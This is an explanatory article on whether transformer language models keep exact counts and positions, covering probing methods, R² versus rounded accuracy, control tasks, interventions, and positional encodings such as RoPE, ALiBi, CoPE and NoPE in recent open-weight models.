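# Counting, sequence position and elapsed-token tracking in transformer models

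## What would it mean for a transformer to keep an exact count or position?

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in text as a sequence of small units, called tokens, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as the standard architecture for building large language models. The architecture has no counter that goes up by one each time a token arrives, yet many tasks require a count or a position. For example, reporting the length of a list requires a count of its items, and wrapping text at a fixed width requires some record of how much text has appeared since the last line break. Researchers are still studying whether transformers represent such numbers exactly or only as estimates that are good enough on short inputs.

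Researchers studying whether transformers keep an exact count or position make three claims that are easy to confuse: that the number can be worked out from the model's internal vectors, that the number obtained this way is exactly right, and that the model's output depends on it. Evidence for the first claim does not support the other two.

### How a transformer turns tokens into an answer

Suppose each word in the sentence "the dog chased the cat past the gate" is one token, though models split rarer words into several. The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, so all three occurrences of "the" start with the same vector. Some designs add position information at this stage, and others apply it later.

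Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

Each transformer layer only adds to a running total, called the residual stream. A number that an early layer puts there can therefore still be present many layers later, unless a layer in between cancels it.

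Only attention moves information between tokens. To update "gate", the model computes a score for each token in the sentence. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The attention output is the weighted average of vectors derived from the eight tokens. A causal mask restricts the average to the token itself and the ones before it, so "chased" draws on three tokens and "gate" on all eight. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) works through a small model whose whole attention table has eight rows and eight columns, with each row summing to one.

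An average is awkward for counting because it gives only a proportion, and a count also requires the total number of tokens. If "gate" spreads its attention weight evenly, the three occurrences of "the" receive 3/8 of it. If the sentence is written out twice, the last token gives the six occurrences 6/16, which is the same share.

The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), can turn such a proportion into some other value because it applies linear maps with a nonlinear function between them. It works only on the current token's vector, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes. Most models also apply layer normalization, which shifts and rescales a vector to a standard size. In the model of *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), the attention and feed-forward blocks each normalize their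 input first, one token's vector at a time. This would erase a count stored only in a vector's length, so the count has to change the vector's direction to be preserved.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the final token's vector again and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry. This produces the logits, one score for each possible next token, which softmax turns into probabilities. If the model has computed a count internally, that count can affect the answer only through these scores. When asked how often "the" occurs in the sentence, a model that picks its most probable token answers correctly if "3" has the highest logit.

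### Index, count and elapsed tokens

Three different numbers belong to the last word of the example. Its index, the token's place in the sequence, is 8 (counting from 1; some papers start at 0). The count of "the" up to that point is 3. The elapsed-token count, meaning the number of tokens since some landmark, is 5 if the landmark is "chased". A landmark could equally be a line break or the first token of the model's own answer. Small changes to the sentence move these numbers separately:

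| Sentence | Index of last word | Count of "the" | Tokens since "chased" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the dog chased the cat past the gate | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| yesterday the dog chased the cat past the gate | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| the dog chased a cat past the gate | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| past the gate the dog chased the cat | 8 | 3 | 2 |

In a list of identical items, count, index and distance from the start can't be separated in this way. In "a a a a a", the *n*th token has index *n* and count *n*, and is *n* − 1 tokens after the first. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested 205 language models on lists of this kind with a delimiter between the items. The delimiter puts item *n* at position 2*n* − 1, but the three numbers still increase together. A model that gets the count right on such a list may be using the index or the distance from the start, and its answers would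 be the same.

Dai and Fan also built mixed sequences of length *L*, in which a target item occurs *k* times among distractors, and varied *k* and *L* independently to separate the count from the length. The formula they had fitted on the uniform lists to read the count from a model's vectors did not generalize to the mixed sequences.

### Exactness and R²

A count is a whole number, but a measurement on a model's vectors usually gives a decimal such as 2.8. Here, an estimate is exact if it is less than one half from the true value, so that it rounds to the correct integer. If "the" occurs three times, 2.8 rounds to the correct count, but 2.4 does not. Rounded accuracy is the share of estimates that round to the correct integer.

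Papers often report a different statistic:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean).

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the mean every time. It compares the errors with the spread of the true values, so it can be high even when the errors are large, if the true values are widely spread. For example, a readout might predict the values 1 to 300, all equally frequent, with normally distributed errors that have mean zero and standard deviation 3. The variance of the true values is (300² − 1)/12, or about 7,500, and the variance of the errors is 9, so R² is 1 − 9/7,500, or about 0.999. But such an error falls within half a unit of zero only about 13% of the time, so the readout is wrong in roughly seven cases out of eight after rounding to the nearest integer.

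| True values | Standard deviation of error | R² | Exact after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 300 | 3 | 0.9988 | 13% |
| 1 to 300 | 1 | 0.9999 | 38% |
| 1 to 300 | 0.25 | 0.99999 | 95% |
| 3 to 15 | 3 | 0.36 | 13% |
| 3 to 15 | 0.25 | 0.996 | 95% |

A high R² does not show an exact count. The readout in the last row has a lower R² than the one in the first, but it is exact about seven times as often. To show that a count is exact, one needs the readout's accuracy after rounding, or at least the size of its error in items.

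Published results show the same gap. In six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), Dai and Fan read the running count with an R² between 0.94 and 0.999 and typical errors of 0.2 to 3.2 items. When rounded to an integer, their readouts matched the true count in 69% to 96% of cases in the early layers and less often in later ones. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, reports an R² of 0.997 for the open-weight model Qwen3-8B and describes it as near-perfect fidelity. On the examples that Garcia classes as easy, the best R² is 0.949. These figures don't show how often the rounded readout is right, or whether the lower R² on easy examples reflects larger errors or only a narrower range of counts.

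A model can also have partial information that does little to limit the size of its error. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers to follow a running product of permutations. One of their tasks has 12 possible states, which fall into three classes of four. The model gave the right class 99.96% of the time and the exact state 24.98% of the time, about the same as picking at random within the class. Similarly, a transformer might represent whether a count is odd or even without representing the count itself.

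Some purposes do not require an exact count or position. *How Much is Left?* (2026) concerns how much text a model has left to write, and treats this as an approximate quantity to which the theoretical limits on exact counting do not apply.

### What a claim of exactness has to specify

Even if a readout rounds correctly in every test, it remains unclear up to what length and on which inputs it works, whether a single readout works for all positions, and whether the model's own answer depends on the value it reads.

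Every experiment stops at some length, and a count that is exact up to 50 need not be exact at 51. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear readout on lists of 3 to 10 words and applied it to lists of 11 to 15. Its average prediction stayed near 9.9 whatever the true length, and after rounding it was never right. When they instead held out one length at a time, from 11 to 14, and fitted on all the others up to 15, the readout got the missing length right more than 70% of the time. The vectors supported interpolation within a range, a much weaker property than a scale that continues beyond it.

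The choice of test inputs also limits a claim. A test on a row of repeated a's gives little evidence about whether a model can count the nouns in a sentence, and Dai and Fan's readout for uniform lists failed on their own mixed sequences.

If a separate readout is fitted for each position, the one for the eighth token can return 8 every time without using the vector at all, so its success doesn't show that the vector encodes position. A single linear formula that gives the index at every position is a far stronger finding, because a later layer could apply the same formula everywhere. A classifier's success can also be weak evidence. *RepProbe* (2026), which tests whether video language models can count repeated actions, uses a linear classifier with 20 classes, one for each count from 1 to 20. It cannot return a count above 20, and because it has separate weights for each count, it can work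 even if the counts do not lie in order along any line.

Whether the answer depends on the value is a causal matter, and no readout settles it.

### Probes and control tasks

Researchers call these readouts probes. To build one, they run many texts through a model with fixed weights, save the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token, and label each vector with the true value, such as the count of "the" so far. They then train a small second model to predict the label from the vector. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Researchers keep the probe this simple because, as *RepProbe* points out, it can recover only what is already linearly present, and the model's own output layer is also linear after normalization.

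A probe can still succeed by learning the task itself. Vectors in current models have thousands of entries. If there is one vector for each count and there are fewer counts than entries, a linear formula can fit almost any labels perfectly, even meaningless ones. Dai and Fan therefore call R² on the fitting data vacuous. They penalize large weights and test each probe on counts excluded entirely from the fitting data.

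Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed another check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same type of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe should get them right only by memorizing each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On part-of-speech tagging with vectors from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer did almost equally well on the real task, scoring 97.2% and 97.3%. On the control task they scored 71.2% and 92.8%, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5 points.

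For counts, a common variant shuffles the true labels among the examples. When Ait Hou and colleagues did this for lists of 13 different lengths, rounded accuracy fell from 0.92–0.98 to about 0.07, close to the chance rate of one in 13.

Shuffling labels freely rules out memorization, but it does not rule out a probe that works from position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from a model's internal states, and success rates vary by position. One of its controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate, so a probe that uses only position does as well on the control as on the real labels. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is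 chance and 1 is perfect ranking. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between texts, to similar effect. On a bracket-matching task, its control probes stayed near 0.242, the accuracy that position alone allows, while the real probes reached 1.000.

How the labels are shuffled matters for lists of identical items. Shuffling them across all positions drops accuracy to chance, so the probe passes, although it may have been reading the index. Shuffling them within each position changes nothing, because every list has the same count at the same position. Selectivity is then zero, which is correct because the count and the index cannot be separated on such lists.

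Selectivity is more useful as a warning than as a measurement. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the best model for Hewitt and Liang's control task is a pure memorizer, which makes the task unlike natural language. The experiments in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also suggest that control accuracy does not depend on the probe alone, since it fell substantially when vectors from a random model replaced those from the trained one.

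### Interventions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, reports that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in models' activations, but cautions that drawing conclusions from its presence still requires care. *How Much is Left?* avoids the word "plan" for its own findings because a model may never use an estimate that researchers can read from its activations. A count can even be readable inside a model that answers wrongly. To find out whether the answer depends on the count, a researcher has to change the count inside the model and see what happens to the answer.

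To clamp the count in the example sentence, one could run the model up to some layer, change the vector at the final token so that the probe returns 5 instead of 3, and then run the remaining layers. If the answer becomes 5, the model was using that value. A transplant replaces the whole vector with one from a donor text in which "the" occurs five times. Ablation removes the direction that the probe found, to test whether the model still answers correctly. Ablation can mislead when the model also holds the number along a second direction, and *Refit the Probe* warns in its subtitle that removing a single direction is no test of necessity.

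Any large edit may disrupt a model, so these experiments need controls too. A sham edit writes the model's own vectors back in and should change nothing. An edit of the same size in a random direction shows how much of the effect comes from disruption alone.

Dai and Fan used a clamp and a transplant at the last token of the prompt. Clamping the count left the answer unchanged at essentially every layer they tried, in all six models. Transplanting the donor's whole last-layer vector carried over the first token of the donor's answer in 20 of 20 trials per model. This worked equally well after they reset the count coordinate to its value before the transplant. So the count was readable from the coordinate at that token, but the answer did not depend on it. But when they shifted the count at all the item tokens instead, midway through the layers, the answer moved in three of the six models,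 by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift.

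## How is position supplied to a transformer, and how precisely?

Attention takes a weighted average of token vectors, which does not depend on their order, so position has to be supplied separately. Designers have added it to the token vectors or the attention scores and, more recently, supplied it through layers that blend each token with its neighbours. The method determines whether the calculation uses an exact index or only the distance between two tokens, and at what length different distances become indistinguishable.

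### Attention without order

To decide how much token *i* draws on token *j*, an attention layer multiplies the vector of token *i* by one learned matrix, which gives a query qᵢ, and the vector of token *j* by another, which gives a key kⱼ. The score is their dot product, scaled by the number of entries *d*:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d.

Softmax then gives the weights for averaging a third set of vectors, the values. A layer usually runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

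The positions *i* and *j* serve only as labels in this formula. Without a mask or an encoding, "chased" has the same output in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", because its query is the same and it meets the same five keys and values, only in a different order. Li's survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) gives the general rule as Attn(PX) = P Attn(X), where X has one row per token and P reorders the rows. Reordering the input therefore only reorders the output. The rest of each layer works on one token at a time, so adding layers does not change this. Such a model could not determine who chased whom, though it could compute that "the" makes up two fifths of the sentence.

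Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that models with a causal mask can process order without any positional encoding, while models that attend in both directions treat their input as a bag of words. The causal mask provides information about order because earlier tokens average over fewer terms.

### Absolute embeddings

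Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer in 2017, added a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer:

input at position i = token vector + pᵢ.

In GPT-2 and GPT-3, pᵢ is row *i* of a table that the model learns in training. Each row has its own vector, so the model receives the exact index, but as a label rather than a number. Li notes that nothing in the design relates neighbouring rows, so the model must learn from data that row 137 follows row 136. Adding pᵢ to the word's embedding also mixes position with word identity in a single vector. The table's length sets the maximum input length, because positions beyond the last row have no vector.

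Vaswani and colleagues themselves used a formula instead of a table. It fills the position vector, of length D, with pairs of numbers:

sin(i·θᵣ), cos(i·θᵣ), where θᵣ = 10000^(−2r/D) and r = 0, 1, 2, …

Each pair of entries is a point that moves around a circle by θᵣ radians per token. For a vector of eight entries, the four speeds are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, so the pairs complete a turn about every 6.3, 63, 628 and 6,283 tokens. The fastest pair separates neighbours clearly but can give distant positions nearly the same angle. Positions 0 and 710, for example, differ by only 0.00006 radians on it, because 710 radians is almost exactly 113 full turns. The slowest pair separates those two positions by 0.71 radians but moves by only 0.001 radians from one token to the next, so a model needs both pairs to identify a position.

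Shifting the position by a fixed number of tokens rotates each pair by a fixed angle, whatever the starting point. The dot product of two position vectors is therefore the sum of cos((i − j)θᵣ) over all pairs, which depends only on the offset i − j. Attention, however, compares sums of token and position vectors after multiplying them by learned matrices, and Li stresses that the model still has to learn to use the structure. The formula also gives a vector for any position, however large, but the trained matrices may not handle it well. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) lists overfitting to the training lengths as a risk of both the table and the formula.

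### Relative biases and distance penalties

Shaw and colleagues (2018) supplied the offset between each pair of tokens instead of each token's index. For each offset from −K to K, their model learns one vector to add to the key and another to add to the value. It treats any offset outside this range as K or −K, whichever is closer, so the vectors distinguish distances up to K but not beyond it.

The T5 model uses a single learned number in place of these vectors:

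score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + b[bucket(j − i)].

The buckets are narrow at short distances and widen roughly logarithmically, and all distances past a threshold share one bucket. For example, suppose there are 32 buckets, with one for each distance from 0 to 15 and sixteen more that widen towards 128. Distances 16 to 18 then share a bucket, as do 99 to 112, and the last bucket covers everything from 113 upwards. Heads learn different values of *b* but use the same buckets, so comparing heads does not distinguish a distance of 113 from one of 5,000. Distances are merged so that an unfamiliar distance gets a bias the model has already trained with.

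ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which Press, Smith and Lewis proposed in 2021, subtracts a penalty that grows in proportion to distance:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d − m·|i − j|.

The slope *m* is fixed and differs between heads. Every distance has its own penalty, but softmax limits how much the model can use it. If all tokens match the query equally well, each step back multiplies the weight by e^(−m). With a slope of 0.5, a token 20 places back gets about 0.00005 times the weight of the current one. With a slope of 0.005, it gets about 90% of that weight, but neighbouring tokens then differ in weight by only half a percent. The penalty keeps growing linearly past the trained length, so a head with a steep slope makes almost no use of the additional text.

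The model of Shaw and colleagues can pass information about distance to later layers through the vectors added to the values, as a weighted average over all the tokens it attends to. T5's biases and ALiBi's penalties change only the weights of the average. A model with either of them can determine that a landmark lies 20 tokens back only from the effect of that distance on the attention output.

### Rotary encoding

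Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021, has the same limitation but enters the attention score differently. As Kim, Min and Cho (2022) restate in *TransforMatcher*, RoPE aims to make the dot product of a query at position *m* and a key at position *n* depend only on the two tokens' content and on m − n.

In two dimensions, let R(φ) be the matrix that turns a vector by the angle φ. RoPE turns the query by mθ and the key by nθ before taking the dot product. Turning two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so one can turn both back by mθ. The query is then in its original direction, and the key has turned by (n − m)θ in total:

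(R(mθ)q) · (R(nθ)k) = q · R((n − m)θ)k.

For a numerical example, let q = (1, 0), k = (0.6, 0.8) and θ = 30°, and leave out the division by √d.

| Query position | Key position | Offset | Rotated query | Rotated key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | (−0.87, 0.50) | (−0.39, 0.92) | 0.80 |
| 105 | 102 | 3 | (0, −1) | (−0.60, −0.80) | 0.80 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | (−0.87, 0.50) | (−0.99, 0.12) | 0.92 |
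| 5 | 5 | 0 | (−0.87, 0.50) | (−0.92, −0.39) | 0.60 |
| 17 | 2 | 15 | (−0.87, 0.50) | (−0.39, 0.92) | 0.80 |

The first two rows have the same score even though their rotated vectors are entirely different. Each rotated vector contains its absolute position, but that position cancels in the dot product of the query and key. The values usually aren't rotated, so they don't carry the angle into the layer's output either.

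The score is also a poor measure of distance. It rises from 0.60 at offset 0 to 0.99 at offset 2, then falls, and the pattern repeats every 12 tokens, so offsets 3 and 15 give the same result. Real heads reduce the ambiguity by splitting the query and key into many pairs of entries with different speeds. With 128 entries and the usual base of 10,000, there are 64 pairs, with periods from 6.3 to about 54,000 tokens. But Li notes that nothing guarantees that attention declines steadily with distance. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that trained heads concentrate either on slow pairs, where distance has little influence, or on fast pairs, in a way that strongly favours recent tokens.

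The slow pairs cause problems when an input is longer than the training sequences. Meta trained Llama 2 on sequences of 4,096 tokens, over which the slowest of the 64 pairs turns only 27 degrees, so a longer input produces angles that never occurred in training. Li reports a calculation by Liu and colleagues that 92 of the 128 entries complete at least one full turn within 4,096 tokens, leaving 36 that do not.

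One remedy, position interpolation, divides every position by a constant so that the longer text fits into the old range of angles. Going from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens requires dividing by 16. Neighbouring tokens then differ by 1/16 of a radian on the fastest pair instead of a full radian, which reduces local precision. YaRN, a later method, avoids much of this loss by slowing the pairs by different amounts. Its published settings for Llama models apply the full slowdown to pairs that complete less than one turn in the original training length, and leave pairs that complete more than 32 turns unchanged.

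Developers can also raise the base, which slows all but the fastest pair, and continue training on long texts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*When Precision Meets Position*, 2024) trained Llama-2-7B on inputs of 32,000 tokens with different bases and tested it at that length on RULER, a benchmark of long-input tasks. The model scored 15.2 with a base of 10,000, 76.1 with 5 million and 74.0 with 1 billion.

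### Rounding in bfloat16

The cancellation in RoPE assumes exact arithmetic, but developers commonly train language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. It represents every integer up to 256, then every second one up to 512 and every fourth one up to 1,024, so position 257 becomes 256. Around 100,000 the representable integers are 512 apart, and 100,000 itself becomes 99,840. A program that stored positions in this format before computing the angles would give hundreds of neighbouring tokens in that range the same rotation.

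In the implementation that Wang and colleagues describe, the program performs the rotation in the 32-bit format float32, which represents every integer up to about 16.8 million. It then converts the rotated queries and keys to bfloat16, because FlashAttention2, a fast attention program, requires 16-bit inputs. Rotating in float32 removes the large error, but the conversion leaves a small one. In the example above, rounding the rotated vectors to bfloat16 and adding up the products at higher precision gives a score of 0.7994 for positions 5 and 2, and 0.8008 for positions 105 and 102. A score difference of that size changes an attention weight by about 0.14%, roughly the gap between 1/700 and 1/701, which matters for any method that has to recover a token count from an attention weight.

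Wang and colleagues measured the effect in Llama-2-7B by adding a constant to all positions, which should leave the attention weights unchanged. They compared shifts from 0 to 2,000 with a shift of 16 on 50 texts of 4,096 tokens. The attention weights changed with the shift in bfloat16 but not in float32. The change was smaller in a model with random parameters than in the trained one. Almost all of it came from attention to the first token, and the error in that token's scores grew as they lengthened the text from 64 to 8,192 tokens. Without the first token, attention among the remaining tokens still depended only on their relative positions.

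Wang and colleagues also tested whether this affects performance. When developers pack several documents into one long training sequence and block attention between them, restarting positions at each document should give the same result as letting them run on. In a model trained at 128,000 tokens, restarting raised the RULER score at full length from 64.3 to 65.8. With a training mix that contained more long documents, the score rose only from 64.0 to 64.1. Each score comes from a single training run, averaged over its last few checkpoints, so the evidence for a practical effect is weak. They only hypothesize that RoPE works partly as an absolute encoding in bfloat16.

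Their proposed remedy, AnchorAttention, gives all the packed documents one shared start token at a fixed position. It scored 66.2 in the first of these settings, against 62.8 for ordinary attention over the whole sequence, but blocking attention between documents and restarting the positions had already achieved most of that gain.

### Counting only selected tokens

All the schemes described so far measure distance in tokens. *Contextual Position Encoding* (Golovneva, Wang and colleagues, 2024) begins with the task of attending to the last x in a sequence of x's and y's, for which tokens are the wrong unit. Suppose the content of an x gives it a score advantage of Δ over a y, and each step back lowers the score by δ. An x at distance *i* has a net advantage of Δ − *i*δ over a y at the current position, so the y gets more attention once *i* exceeds Δ/δ. A smaller δ extends the range, but it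 also makes the last x harder to separate from the one before it.

Their method, CoPE, lets the model choose which tokens count towards the distance. For the current token *i* it computes a gate for each earlier token *k*, using the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It then adds up the gates:

gate(i, k) = sigmoid(qᵢ · kₖ)

position(i, j) = gate(i, j) + gate(i, j + 1) + … + gate(i, i).

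If every gate is 1, a token's position is its distance from the current token plus one. If the gates are 1 for "the" and 0 for everything else, then in "the dog chased the cat", measured from "cat", the second "the" has position 1 and the first has position 2. With these gates, the first token's position equals the number of times "the" has appeared so far. Each head has its own queries and keys, so one head can count words while another counts paragraphs.

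This sum does count tokens inside the attention layer, but only approximately, because a sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1. With gates of 0.99 for the right tokens and 0.01 for the wrong ones, a text of 1,000 tokens that contains the target 100 times gives 99 + 9 = 108. To round to 100, the gates would have to be within about 0.0006 of their ideal values. CoPE handles fractional positions by interpolation, so position 2.3 gets 70% of the learned vector for 2 and 30% of the vector for 3. It can also cap positions at a maximum, which Golovneva and colleagues set to 64 in a language model with a context of 1,024 tokens. The cap merges all counts above it, much as T5's last bucket merges long distances. As with T5's biases, the count affects only the attention weights.

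To test counting, they trained small models on sequences of up to 512 operations that set a variable to zero, increment it or do nothing. The model has to print the variable's final value, which never exceeds 10. The error rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Encoding | 1 variable | 3 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 5.3 | 67.6 | 71.5 |
| Relative | 1.1 | 17.8 | 22.4 |
| CoPE | 0.0 | 1.2 | 7.4 |

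With one variable and about twice as many idle operations as in training, CoPE still made no errors, while the relative encoding had an error rate of 8.8%. With far fewer idle operations, CoPE's error rate was 4.0% and the relative encoding's was 34.1%. CoPE also solved a task that requires copying everything except blanks, on which RoPE had an error rate of 40% on familiar lengths and 100% on others. These results show that the unit of distance matters a great deal for counting, though only for counts up to 10. With five variables, CoPE was no longer reliable. On Wikipedia text, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was only slightly lower than the relative encoding's, at 23.5 against 23.8.

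### What current open-weight models use

Li's overview of published reports and configuration files up to August 7, 2026 lists no models that use CoPE. Most open-weight models since 2022 use RoPE. The main exceptions are BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, and newer models that apply RoPE to only part of each query and key or omit it.

| Model | Positional encoding | RoPE base |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | RoPE | 500,000 |
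| Qwen3 | RoPE, with YaRN to go from 32,000 to 131,000 tokens | 1 million |
| Qwen3.6 | Partial RoPE in the full-attention layers, linear attention elsewhere | 10 million |
| LongCat-Flash | RoPE on 64 entries of each query and key, none on 128 | 10 million |
| GLM-5 | RoPE on 64 entries, none on 192 | 1 million |
| Kimi K3 | None | – |

The split in LongCat-Flash and GLM-5 goes back to DeepSeek-V2, which compresses its keys and values to save memory and keeps the rotated entries separate from the compressed ones. The position scheme is unknown for some recent models. Alibaba had published no report, weights or configuration for Qwen3.8-Max by the date of the overview, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 does not describe the model's architecture.

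Many new models are hybrids, which alternate global attention with layers that need less compute because they process only nearby tokens or compress earlier ones. Dawes and colleagues trace a shift in these models' global layers from full RoPE to partial RoPE and then to no positional encoding (NoPE). According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the usual recent pattern is RoPE in the local layers and NoPE in the global ones. Raschka also lists an exception, Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab that uses a relative-position bias.

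A global layer without a position encoding can still favour recent tokens, because the local layers make neighbouring vectors similar. In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to the last *w* tokens. If the attention weights are equal, the outputs at two positions *d* apart are averages that share *w* − *d* tokens. Dawes and colleagues show that their expected cosine similarity is about 1 − *d*/*w*, falling to zero once the windows no longer overlap. For a window of 128 tokens and a distance of 10, the similarity is 0.92. For a global layer that averages over the preceding 1,000 tokens, it is 0.995 at the same distance, so neighbours are almost impossible to tell apart.

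The calculation assumes that token vectors are unrelated, as in an untrained model. But Dawes and colleagues found that in models of 120 and 350 million parameters, the pattern grew stronger during training and carried over to the scores of the global layers. These layers receive a similarity that fades gradually with distance, and no part of the design provides an exact offset.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 goes further and has no explicit encoding in any layer. Raschka calls it the first frontier-level model of this kind that he knows of. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's report on it, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and its context as one million tokens. A listing of its configuration by SemiAnalysis shows the no-encoding option switched on for global attention, which makes up 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which keeps a matrix S of fixed size in place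 of the individual past tokens. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a technical description by the developers of a program for running such models, gives the update at each token as

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ.

The last term stores the new token's value under its key. The factor αₜ, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, shrinks everything stored before, and the first bracket clears whatever the matrix already holds under the same key. Older tokens have gone through more of these steps, so their contributions are weaker, which the model can use to estimate order and distance. However, the model computes αₜ from the current token, so equal distances can produce different amounts of decay. Different distances can also produce the same decay, since a hundred steps at 0.99 and ten steps at 0.9044 both leave about 37% of an entry. The design has no angles to rescale for longer texts, but it supplies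 neither an exact index nor an exact distance, so the model must learn to compute any exact count.

In Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Raschka dates to November 4, 2026, Moonshot kept the 69 KDA layers and replaced global attention in the other 24 with sparse attention. In those 24 layers, a learned selector picks up to 2,048 positions for each query, so on longer texts they no longer average over every earlier token.

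## Can a token's index be read from the model's activations?

Researchers have trained small models without any positional encoding. Nothing in the input of such a model gives a token's index, so if a probe can recover it, the network must have computed it. Probes do recover the index from these models, but only approximately, and less precisely for tokens further from the start. In models that have an encoding, the index is sometimes easier to read and sometimes much harder, depending on the type of encoding and whether there is a causal mask.

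### Probes on models without an encoding

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained four versions of a 24-layer language model with 1.3 billion parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens. The version without a positional encoding predicted text almost as well as the others, with a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for a learned table, 12.93 for the sinusoidal formula and 12.51 for ALiBi.

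For each layer, they then trained a probe with one hidden layer to choose among the 1,024 possible positions, and measured the average distance between its choice and the true index. Choosing a position at random gives an average distance of about 341 tokens, and always choosing the middle gives 256. At the input to the model without an encoding, the probe did no better than a random baseline. Within four layers, the error fell below the ALiBi model's, and by the middle of the network it was about as low as with the learned table. The error rose again in the last layers of all the models.

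The probe's predictions were accurate at the start of a sequence but more scattered later on, so they give only a rough index for most tokens. The average distance between predicted and true positions also doesn't show how often the prediction was exactly right.

To test whether the model uses the position information that the probe reads, Haviv and colleagues picked one token in each of 100 texts, shuffled all the tokens before it, and measured how well the model predicted it. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11. Guessing uniformly from the vocabulary of 267,000 words would give 12.5, so the model had lost nearly all its ability to predict the token. This shows that the model relies on word order, but not that it uses a token's absolute index, because shuffling the earlier tokens doesn't change the index at which the model makes its prediction.

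They suspected that the causal mask supplies the positional information, since a token's index can be worked out from the number of tokens it can attend to. To test this, they trained models without a causal mask, which attend in both directions, to fill in masked words. Without a positional encoding, such a model had a perplexity of 147, compared with about 4 for models with one.

### Computing the index from a start token

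Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that one attention head and one feed-forward layer can be enough to compute the index. Their proof gives explicit weights, for texts that begin with a special start token:

1. The first entry of every token's vector is 1. The second entry is 1 for the start token and 0 for all others. The third entry is 0 everywhere.
2. The head computes its keys from the first entry only, so all the keys are identical. The token at index *t*, counting the start token as 1, therefore gives each of the *t* tokens it can see a weight of 1/*t*.
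3. The head takes its values from the second entry. The weighted average is (1 + 0 + … + 0)/*t* = 1/*t*, and the head writes it into the third entry.
4. The feed-forward layer converts 1/*t* to *t*.

The start token occurs exactly once, so attention can use it as a reference to measure how many other tokens there are. Without a start token this method fails, and on some inputs every other method fails too. For example, in a row of identical tokens with no start token, the attention averages are the same at every position. A model without positional encoding then has the same vector at every position in every layer, so no probe can tell the positions apart.

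With exact arithmetic, 1/*t* determines the index completely. The difficulty is that neighbouring values move closer together as the text gets longer:

1/*t* − 1/(*t* + 1) = 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)).

The gap between 1/*t* and 1/(*t* + 1), relative to 1/*t*, is 1/(*t* + 1). The relative gap matters in a floating-point format such as bfloat16 because rounding errors grow in proportion to the number.

| Index *t* | 1/*t* | Gap to the next value | Relative gap | Indices with the same value in bfloat16 |
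|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 9% | 10 only |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1% | 100 only |
| 190 | 0.0053 | 0.00003 | 0.5% | 190 and 191 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.1% | 997 to 1,004 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.01% | 9,963 to 10,010 |

Indices 190 and 191 are the first neighbours for which 1/*t* rounds to the same bfloat16 value. From there on, a single bfloat16 entry gives the index to within about half a percent at best. This assumes the entry was zero before the head wrote to it, as in the proof. If it already contained a 1, the sum 1 + 1/*t* would leave far fewer digits for the fraction, and indices 14 and 15 would round to the same value.

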